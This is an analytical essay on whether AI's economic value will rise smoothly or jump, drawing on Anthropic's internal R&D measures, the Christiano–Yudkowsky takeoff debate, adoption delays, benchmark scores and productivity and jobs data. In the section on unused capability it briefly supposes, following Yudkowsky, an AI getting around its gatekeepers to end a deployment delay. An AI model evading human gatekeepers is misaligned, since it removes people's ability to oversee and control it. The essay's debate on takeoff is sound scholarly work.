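Writing code is the part of AI research that people have handed over to AI most completely. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The figure for September was over 90 per cent, according to Anthropic's October securities filing.

The amount of code each engineer contributes was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, and by the third quarter it was more than 45 times, according to the October filing.

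Code is a poor measure of research, as Anthropic acknowledges. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold increase in code implies coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One commenter on Kwa's argument argues that a researcher who spends half their time coding and the other half on essential work could use at most twice as much code, however fast the machine wrote it. Another reports testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

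If we take the latest figures at face value, code per engineer has risen more than 45-fold while the pace of progress has roughly doubled. Some of the gap probably comes from code that people wouldn't have bothered to write before. The rest is what we would expect if other parts of research limit the overall pace.

Surveys of researchers don't settle the matter either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. METR (2026) criticised the company's use of an earlier survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility, described by Christiano, of a large acceleration before full automation.

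Claude's research skills are very uneven. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people still chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

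Choosing the next step is harder for Claude. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude's skills are therefore as uneven as the uneven skills argument assumes. But researchers already use the strongest ones every day, so they benefit without waiting for the weakest to catch up.

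The figure that looks most like a sudden handover is Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the measure to let the public track how far AI is building its own successors. The share was 26 per cent in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It had been under 1 per cent in February, so it doubled about every five or six weeks. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

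The share of projects that AI leads can rise much faster than AI's contribution. If AI's part in a typical project grew steadily from 40 to 60 per cent, its contribution would rise by half, but the number of projects it led could go from almost none to almost all. METR's estimates give a rough comparison. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI accounts for about 40 per cent of current progress (0.8 out of 2). That is more than the share of work it leads, as expected if much of its contribution still comes from people using it as a tool.

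Together, the figures seem to show that tools are contributing rapidly more and have completely taken over some tasks, such as writing code. They don't show a sudden handover of research as a whole. On this evidence, Christiano was right that people and AI would speed up research together well before AI could do it alone. How much longer they will work together is much less certain. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027.

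Faster AI progress doesn't by itself make the final jump in value larger. In the earlier worked example with a transfer fraction of 0.6, replacing the person brings a 1.67-fold jump whether the machine took ten years or one to reach that point. But the person would have nearly six years to benefit from the tool at the original pace, a little under three if AI improved twice as fast, and seven months if it improved ten times as fast. The jump also stays the same size only if the transfer fraction stays at 0.6, even though people would have much less time to learn to use each new tool before a better one replaced it.

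## Will complementary tools be built and used in time?

The fewer people use a complementary tool, the less it softens the change. In the earlier worked example, people with the tool had reached a skill level of 24 when a machine with a level of 40 replaced them, while people without it were still at 10. If only half of them had used the tool, their average would have been 17, and replacement would have brought a 2.35-fold jump instead of a 1.67-fold one. If only a fifth had used it, the jump would have been 3.1-fold, close to the fourfold jump that comes with no tool.

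### Early versions, prototypes and permission

Yudkowsky thinks the last version of a technology before a breakthrough often has little effect on the world, and he debated this with Christiano in 2021. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His example closest to a workplace tool was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but the first was not.

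The market value of one company is weak evidence here. A slightly worse shop may lose nearly all its customers to the best one, so a company's value shows whether it won the market but is a poor measure of how much customers gained along the way. Yudkowsky allowed that whole industries may earn money before their greatest achievement, though he thought this would not change the final outcome. AlphaFold is a better example for his argument because it concerns usefulness directly.

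Christiano answered that the size of a jump depends on when developers build the first version. If they build it before it could matter much, it will be weak, and its value will grow as they improve it. He applied this to Codex, then OpenAI's new coding model. He thought Codex was not yet useful, and guessed that its value would quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should greatly surprise him.

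Coding assistants spread while they were still far from replacing programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that they came into widespread use among software developers within one to four years of their release. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give a general reason to expect this. A machine that works alone must be nearly flawless, whereas a tool only has to improve its user's work, as a stethoscope does for a doctor. But a tool that sometimes gives wrong advice helps only users who can tell when to ignore it, and the doctors in the trials described earlier often couldn't.

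Yudkowsky also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. Christiano replied that earlier systems could have done almost the same thing more slowly. If a prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, he argued, another system could have done so in a month years earlier, and would have got there first. He added that large leads are rare in fields that already have heavy investment. DeepMind's Go program pulled far ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers, whereas he expected AI developers to have invested trillions of dollars by the time it mattered. He accepted that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

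Even a finished product may need regulatory approval before people can use it. Yudkowsky imagined a company that could build a true self-driving car with the same AI technology that was about to end the world, but regulators would approve the car a few years too late. Flawless translation software wouldn't remove the laws that restrict trade and hiring across borders. In his view, cleverness brings economic rewards only when there is enough of it to get around the rules, as Bitcoin did. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, so he saw little point in measuring an AI takeoff by economic output.

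Christiano thought AI had plenty of room to create value in factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment, and that every government was unlikely to block it. He also expected a middle stage between today's AI, which firms are slow to deploy, and powerful AI, which they could deploy quickly. He thought self-driving cars would probably be common by the time anyone built a much better one, so the improvement might reach cars already on the road. Driverless taxis have since spread gradually, city by city, which fits neither prediction especially well.

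The objection about permission is stronger against machines that replace people than against tools that help them. A law that requires a person to make a decision doesn't usually forbid that person from using software. The US patent office began adding AI search to its examiners' software in 2021, and by June 2024 almost 80 per cent of examiners had used at least one AI feature, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. The examiners still judge the applications themselves. A government office therefore adopted a complementary tool within about three years, though the figure includes examiners who used a feature even once.

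### How unused capability builds up

When AI abilities grow faster than their use, existing AI systems could do things that nobody is using them for, which is called unused capability here. Tom Davidson notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that deployment decisions have much more influence on how fast AI's effects grow than on how fast its abilities do.

Suppose two clinics each see 100 patients a week, and the best available AI tool would let them see 20 per cent more each year. One always uses the tool that was the best two years earlier. The other can't use AI until the law changes in year 6.

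| Year | Patients the best tool would allow | Clinic two years behind | Clinic with no AI until year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 144 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 207 | 144 | 100 |
| 5 | 249 | 173 | 100 |
| 6 | 299 | 207 | 299 |
| 8 | 430 | 299 | 430 |

A steady delay doesn't cause a jump in output. The clinic that is always two years behind starts late, then grows by 20 per cent a year, like the technology. It could always see 44 per cent more patients with tools that already exist, but this would cause a jump only if the delay suddenly disappeared. The clinic that had to wait triples its output in year 6. If its staff needed three years to learn the tool, its output would climb very steeply instead of jumping, rising by 73 per cent a year to reach 516 in year 9.

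When AI improves faster, more of its capability goes unused even if firms adopt new tools as quickly as before, because the same delay leaves them further behind. If the tool improved twice as fast, by 44 per cent a year, a clinic two years behind could double its output by catching up.

The clinic that had to wait resembles a case Christiano discussed. He conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research until one day they became willing. Such a delay matters most in AI research, because the capability released when it ends also helps produce more capability. The leading laboratories in 2026 aren't in this position, since they already use AI throughout their research. A hospital system or a building industry could still have such a delay within its own field, where the jump would be smaller. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody has to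 become willing, because an AI that could get around the gatekeepers would end the delay by itself.

Blocking a tool may also keep it from improving. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the argument, from the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, that each round of AI progress has to wait until the last one is widely deployed. If so, a clinic that bans AI would find only a mediocre tool available in year 6, provided that other clinics had banned AI too. The essay mentions that skills such as coding may be an exception, because developers can improve them in the laboratory. It also mentions the suggestion that a superhuman coder might have picked up general skills that help it advance quickly in other fields. Unused capability should therefore build up most in fields where AI can learn without customers, or where it can apply what it learned in another field.

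### Why capability goes unused in 2026

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it a "capability overhang". It reports that a typical "power user" of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, uses seven times as much computing for reasoning as a typical user. This suggests that counting users overstates how much of the available capability they use. However, the figure doesn't show that power users get seven times the value, and OpenAI has an interest in people using more.

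AI laboratories have stronger models than those they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal progress becomes visible and earns money only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. It also means a larger jump for the rest of the economy when the models are released. If a laboratory's internal models were six months ahead and usefulness grew by 44 per cent a year, releasing them would make the models available to customers 20 per cent more useful. If they were two years ahead, releasing them would roughly double that usefulness.

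*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that outsiders can see little of a laboratory's gains until it decides to deploy them. Outsiders would therefore have little warning of a large release, while the laboratory's own researchers can use its models before then. So AI research may get its tools early, as Christiano hoped, while the industries that AI later transforms get them late.

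Legal limits and the work of fitting AI into existing practice slow its adoption in medicine. AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training doctors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI could help nurse practitioners, who have more training than other nurses but less than doctors, to diagnose complex conditions. But licensing rules often reserve such diagnoses for doctors, and Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to defend those rules.

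Firms sometimes have good reasons to wait before committing to AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can run a small trial of AI, commit to a full system or do neither. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable, but not necessarily today's system if the firm can't easily change it later. A trial is worthwhile when its lessons will still be useful with the next generation of models. This makes adoption figures hard to interpret, since a firm with many disconnected trials may be failing to commit or preparing for a large change. Smaller firms, which employ 60 per cent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing power or money to integrate AI at all.

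Expecting AGI soon is another reason to wait. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that some organisations may see little point in tools that help workers if machines are about to replace those workers, although they doubt that this is the main explanation. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on an AI tool and $9 million on training its staff and changing how they work. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives this ratio as a possible one for machine learning. If the tool saves $3 million a year, the investment pays for itself after three years and four months. Managers who expect full replacement in three years would therefore expect to lose $1 million. If enough managers think this way, few people will be using such tools when replacement comes, and the jump in economic value will be larger. The investment would still make sense if half of the training also prepared the firm for the machine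 that came next.

Sometimes a useful tool comes late because no one has thought of it. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into buildings, which puts couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot to its app that turns these couriers' typed text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study in which the chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews and then put these couriers ahead of their hearing colleagues, since they tended to have more experience. Smartphones have had voice assistants since 2011. The early ones were much less capable, but a cruder version of the tool could probably have helped years before 2024.

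### The Turing Trap

Developers may also build too few complementary tools. Brynjolfsson distinguishes augmentation, in which machines let people do new things, from automation, in which machines copy what people already do. Automation weakens workers' bargaining power because employers no longer need them. If it goes far enough, most people will depend on the owners of the machines and have no power to change this. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human.

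Brynjolfsson thinks three groups push towards the trap. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people prove that the goal is possible, and inventing a useful task that nobody has done is harder. Managers can easily test a machine that takes over a familiar task, and they don't have to redesign the business around it. Wages are also usually their largest cost. Lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top American federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. A firm with a thousand employees also produces payroll and income taxes that an equally profitable firm with no employees does not.

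He also argues that copying people is the less valuable goal. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. Amazon created far more value by redesigning how people buy books than it could have by replacing bookshop cashiers with robots.

These incentives don't necessarily make a jump more likely. A manager who automates one familiar task at a time spreads the gains over many years, as does one who buys tools. The risk of a jump comes from developers who skip the intermediate products and aim straight for a machine that can do whole jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues think this ambition strongly influences the AI industry, which treats AGI as its highest goal.

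### Good wages and a smooth path

Tools that soften a jump in economic value don't always help the people who use them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe three imaginary AI products for aircraft maintenance. The first tells an untrained person with a screwdriver exactly what to do. The second helps a qualified mechanic diagnose difficult faults, and the third trains mechanics to work on spacecraft. They think only the third clearly helps workers, because it creates demand for new expertise. The first would push down mechanics' pay.

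However, the first product might soften a jump the most. Its user follows every instruction, so nearly all of the machine's diagnostic skill goes into the work, and the transfer fraction is close to one. When robots with good enough hands arrive, diagnosis will hardly improve, because the machine was already doing it. With the second product, a mechanic may overrule good advice, so diagnosis would improve more when the robots arrive.

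Something similar has happened to taxi drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, as the job became easier to enter. Their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for the whole economy. Ride-hailing apps changed the job in several ways, but navigation software was probably part of the reason, since new drivers no longer had to know the streets. Navigation software, the standard example of a tool that delivers a machine's skill early, may therefore also have lowered its users' relative pay.

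Autor and Thompson explain such cases by whether machines take over the expert tasks in a job or the simple ones. Over about forty years, computers took over routine work from accounting and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks, such as filing, and kept the difficult ones. Their wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed training, such as working out prices, so more people could do what was left. Their wages fell by 13 per cent and their numbers rose by 175 per cent. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with an 18 per cent rise in wages.

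The same tool can complement some workers and replace others within one occupation. An AI system that writes routine code gives a senior engineer more time for design, but it takes over the work junior engineers were hired to do. Autor and Thompson expect this to lower beginners' wages and perhaps raise their numbers. They also warn that beginners may need new ways to gain experience. If firms stop training them, fewer people will be able to supervise the next generation of tools, and the period in which people and machines work well together may be shorter.

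### Steering by policy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways in which the American government could encourage AI that helps workers:

- buy and promote such AI in health care and education
- build up expertise in AI within government
- fund research on how people and AI can work together
- run competitions with prizes
- tax labour and capital more equally
- enforce competition law against dominant technology firms
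- give workers a voice in how employers use AI
- protect workers' expertise from uncompensated use as training data
- loosen professional licensing

Government payment rules and looser licensing would put more complementary tools to use. Government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, so the government has a lot of influence over what hospitals buy. It used that influence in a 2009 law that introduced payments and penalties, and the share of hospitals with electronic health records went from about 10 per cent to nearly all of them in less than a decade. Looser licensing would let nurses use diagnostic tools that may already be good enough.

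Taxing labour and capital equally would have a less certain effect, because it might only postpone replacement. As in the earlier worked example, later replacement brings a larger jump if nobody uses the machine as a tool in the meantime, and a jump of the same size if people do. Delay therefore makes the change smoother only if people use the extra time to adopt tools, though it would give workers more years of wages either way.

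The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify the right technologies to support. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he shares the wish for more equal incomes but complains that the proposal leaves him unsure what "pro-worker AI" is. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, adds that the effects of technology on jobs depend on millions of decisions that no plan can foresee. The two kinds of clerk support this criticism, since few people in 1980 could have guessed which kind would become better paid because of computers. The criticism has less force if the aim is a smooth path, because a government can get hospitals to use a diagnostic tool sooner without knowing whose wages it will raise.

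### Is full automation inevitable?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, think it is futile to steer AI towards tools that complement workers. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between such tools and full replacement a "false choice". They argue that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. In their view, anyone who refuses to build such machines will lose to someone who does.

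Barnett and colleagues support this with the history of invention. Two people filed patent papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876, and British and German engineers developed the jet engine independently in the 1930s. If inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them, then no single inventor's choice matters much. Countries have restricted nuclear power, but other energy sources do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is a real counterexample, but add that it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage.

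All of this is evidence about where technology ends up, much more than about how or when it gets there. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that AI will at first assist people because its abilities are limited, and that governments may be able to delay or regulate its use. A smoother path requires no more than that. Even if full automation were certain to come in 2040, the jump in value would be much smaller if people had spent the 2030s using good tools. Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in reply to Mechanize that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Getting complementary tools a few years earlier could be enough to smooth the change, as long as people use them during those years.

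## Has economic value jumped when AI abilities have?

In October 2025 the best AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of work by itself, could complete 2.5 per cent of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. In November 2026 the best agent completed 41.3 per cent. If economic value followed ability closely, a change this large should affect what customers pay for AI, economic output or employment.

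### The Remote Labor Index

The scores come from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

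Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest scores. The model passed 41.3 per cent of projects, compared with 17.9 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21 per cent.

A pass mark set at professional quality can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose the evaluators scored each piece of AI work for quality, and 100 was the lowest score a client would accept. Scores across projects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows what happens as the average score rises ten points at a time. Its last column assumes a person could finish or repair any work that scores at least 70.

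| Average quality | Work a client would accept as it is | Work a person could finish |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 31% |
| 70 | 7% | 50% |
| 80 | 16% | 69% |
| 90 | 31% | 84% |
| 100 | 50% | 93% |

On this scale, raising average quality by a little over half, from 61 to 96, would raise the pass rate more than sixteenfold, from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators which of two agents had come closer to completing each project, and found progress that the pass rate did not show. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons, even though all of them failed nearly every project.

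Someone using the agent as a tool would have seen a gentler rise, because a person can use work that isn't good enough to deliver. The size of the difference depends on what was wrong with the work. In 2025 about 36 per cent of the agents' work was incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted or unusable files, which a person could sometimes fix. But 46 per cent was of poor quality, including child-like drawings that would not have saved a designer any time.

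The latest rise is small when measured in years of progress. If agents had reached 21.3 per cent just before Fable 5.2 appeared, its lead of 20 percentage points would equal about 13 months of progress at the previous year's rate. On the invented quality scale, the lead would equal about six months. Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a discontinuity.

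An agent that fails most projects can still be worth trying first if its work is quick to check. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether a project passed. Suppose a client's time is worth $50 an hour, so a check costs $9.50, and a freelancer would charge the median $200. The client tries the agent and hires the freelancer only if it fails. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, the client loses an average of $4.50 per project at a pass rate of 2.5 per cent, saves $33 at 21.3 per cent and saves $73 at 41.3 per cent. The client breaks even at about 4.8 per cent, and the saving then rises steadily with the pass rate.

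This probably overstates the saving, because a real client has no finished human version to compare with. The projects that agents could complete in 2025 were also cheaper than average. The best agent successfully completed 2.5 per cent of projects, which made up only 1.2 per cent of the collection's total price. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do all remote work.

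### What customers pay

AI revenue has grown quickly, but much less than the pass rate. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier. Fortune put OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, at about $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

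Reported revenue also depends on how companies count sales made through partners. A $70 billion figure for OpenAI circulated in September, and Axios later reported that it included those sales in full. Anthropic counts its revenue that way but OpenAI usually doesn't, so the two companies' usual figures are not directly comparable.

AI revenue is still too small for even rapid growth to affect national output much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But the American economy produces about $34 trillion a year, so $50 billion in OpenAI revenue would be 0.15 per cent of it, even if all the company's customers were American.

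Revenue can also fail to reflect gains that go to customers. Anthropic charges a fifth less per unit of text for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. If both models used the same amount of text on a project, a customer would pay about a third as much for each project that passed. If customers attempted the same number of projects, Anthropic's revenue would fall by a fifth, even though customers would get more than twice as many acceptable results.

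### Building data centres and using them

So far, AI has visibly raised American output through spending on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and through the accompanying rise in share prices. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that without investment in data centres and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025.

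A year later, Furman (2026) estimated a much smaller effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, which used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the economy with and without the boom. In the simulation, data centres had raised output by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The earlier calculation had only removed one kind of spending from the growth figures, whereas the simulation also accounts for imports and for higher interest rates, which discourage other investment. Spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of output, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment.

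Building a data centre adds to output, whether or not anyone later does anything useful with it. Furman's 0.6 per cent therefore includes no gain from using AI. He believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Share prices have moved the most. Seven companies involved in the boom have more than tripled in value since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, while the rest of the American market has risen by about half. Investors may have anticipated much of AI's value years before it arrives, or they may be wrong. In Furman's model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the following year if the gains disappeared along with the data centre boom.

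### Productivity

If people produce more because of AI, output per hour should rise. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first estimate of its annual growth rate for that quarter, 3.6 per cent. The revised figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) is 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020. Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and this 1.3-point revision alone is larger than most plausible effects of AI.

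Productivity rose by 2.4 per cent over the whole year. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so the excess is worth about one month of ordinary progress. Measured against the 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5 per cent, the excess is worth about seven months, which is still far less than a ten-year jump.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused even this much. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that revised national figures were beginning to show gains from AI. Ma (2026) reports a similar view in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. That view is based on the idea of a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls while firms spend time and money on training and reorganisation, then rises as the benefits appear.

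Carollo and colleagues think the faster growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* supports their caution with a measure of productivity that accounts for machines as well as labour, and for how intensively both are used. That measure grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to March 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent, which suggests that better technology contributed almost nothing to growth that year.

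All of these figures predate the latest AI models. The third quarter ended in September, before Fable 5.2 came out, and the measure that CSIS uses stops in March. The figures can show that the AI of early 2026 had not transformed the economy, but they are too early to show the economic effect of AI with a pass rate of 41 per cent.

### Jobs

Employment has changed most clearly for people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied the records of a large American payroll company in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since generative AI spread widely, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The declines were in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate work, and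 young workers fared better where AI mainly assisted them.

Call-centre employment has declined gradually. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that worldwide employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, a fall of slightly under 2 per cent a year. The Philippine industry still added about 60,000 call-centre and office workers in 2025, according to its trade association.

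Firms seem to be reducing their workforces mostly by hiring fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that cut back on hiring expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third left jobs unfilled after people resigned. One had cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent.

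These firms are a seller's own customers, so they are not typical. But the way they adjust would spread the effect of even a sudden change in AI ability over time. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year and replaces none of them takes more than three years to shrink by 30 per cent.

Weak hiring also has other causes. Barr (2026), a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a February speech that the American economy had created almost no jobs over the previous year, and that the labour force had hardly grown either. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on employment have been small and mixed so far, with some signs of harm to early-career workers and to workers in a few narrow occupations.

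### Assisting or handing over

If people mostly use AI to assist their work, value is arriving as the reply to the uneven skills argument predicts. Anthropic's Economic Index gives the most detailed evidence. Its researchers use Claude to sort samples of conversations into five types. Two count as automation, in which the user either hands over a whole task or hands it over and then reports what needs fixing. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something, or learns from it.

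In September 2025, Anthropic classed about half of the conversations on Claude's website as automation. The share was 77 per cent for businesses using the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes a nearly even split between automation and augmentation in the January edition of Anthropic's study, with augmentation slightly ahead. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February. Augmentation had increased slightly on the website, and automation had dropped sharply in the API data.

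Those averages can hide a shift towards automation, because coding work has been moving from the website to the API. Suppose half of website use and 77 per cent of API use is automation. If the API's share of all use grows from a fifth to a half, overall automation rises from 55 to 64 per cent, even if people use each one the same way as before.

The newest edition, from June, gives no overall split, but it shows that how much people delegate depends on the product. People writing a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of conversation in Claude's chat products, but made a single request per session in Claude Code, which can work for hours by itself (Anthropic, 2026). About two-thirds of the difference in delegation came from people giving Claude Code more freedom on the same kinds of task, and the rest came from people using it for different tasks.

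People stay involved in the work as it becomes more valuable. Conversations about the highest-paid third of work contained 1.53 times as many exchanges as those about the lowest-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per exchange. This suggests Claude complements expert work.

The Index can't show directly whether AI is replacing workers, because it classifies conversations, not jobs. When a lawyer asks Claude to translate a letter, the Index counts the task as automated, but Claude still complements the lawyer, who does the rest of the case. If a company doesn't hire a junior lawyer because its senior staff can do more with Claude, the Index records augmentation, even though Claude has replaced a potential hire.

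### Why might value lag behind ability?

AI's measured abilities have risen much faster than output or productivity, and there are four main explanations. The tasks that people still do may limit what a firm can do with better machines. Firms may be slow to adopt AI or reorganise around it. Official statistics may miss its benefits. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, may exaggerate how useful it is. Each explanation leads to different expectations for the next few years.

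| Explanation | Firms that already use AI heavily | Official output growth to about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks limit output | Large gains in some tasks but smaller ones overall | Rises slowly until machines take over the limiting tasks |
| Slow adoption | Large overall gains already | Rises as other firms catch up |
| Poor measurement | Their customers gain more than sales figures show | May change little even if people become much better off |
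| Benchmarks exaggerate ability | Small gains | Stays near its old rate even as test scores approach 100 per cent |

Anthropic is an extreme case of heavy AI use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August 2026, counting only agents that staff used interactively. The company was writing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. The same employees also produced more as they adopted new tools. This is evidence that AI's test scores reflect at least some real usefulness, though the company was studying its own product.

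Human attention now seems to be the limit on output at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. ‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’ (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude's sessions there come from agents waiting for people. Human tasks are therefore already holding back output in an organisation that has largely solved adoption, as weak-link models predict.

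*Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites census data showing that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. But a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries found that 69 per cent of businesses reported using it, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

How large the gap looks depends on which adoption figure is used. Suppose AI makes every firm that uses it 5 per cent more productive, and that all firms are the same size. If 18 per cent of firms use it, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.9 per cent. That could easily go unnoticed if spread over two or three years, so there may be hardly any gap to explain. If 69 per cent use it, productivity rises by about 3.5 per cent, which economists should notice.

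*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply, so both adoption figures could be right. Executives also believed AI had raised productivity more than their firms' measured results showed. Statistics may be missing real gains, particularly since the benefits seemed to come more from innovation and demand than from lower costs, and the value of new or better products is hard to measure. But the executives may also be mistaken, as the programmers in METR's early 2025 trial were about their own speed.

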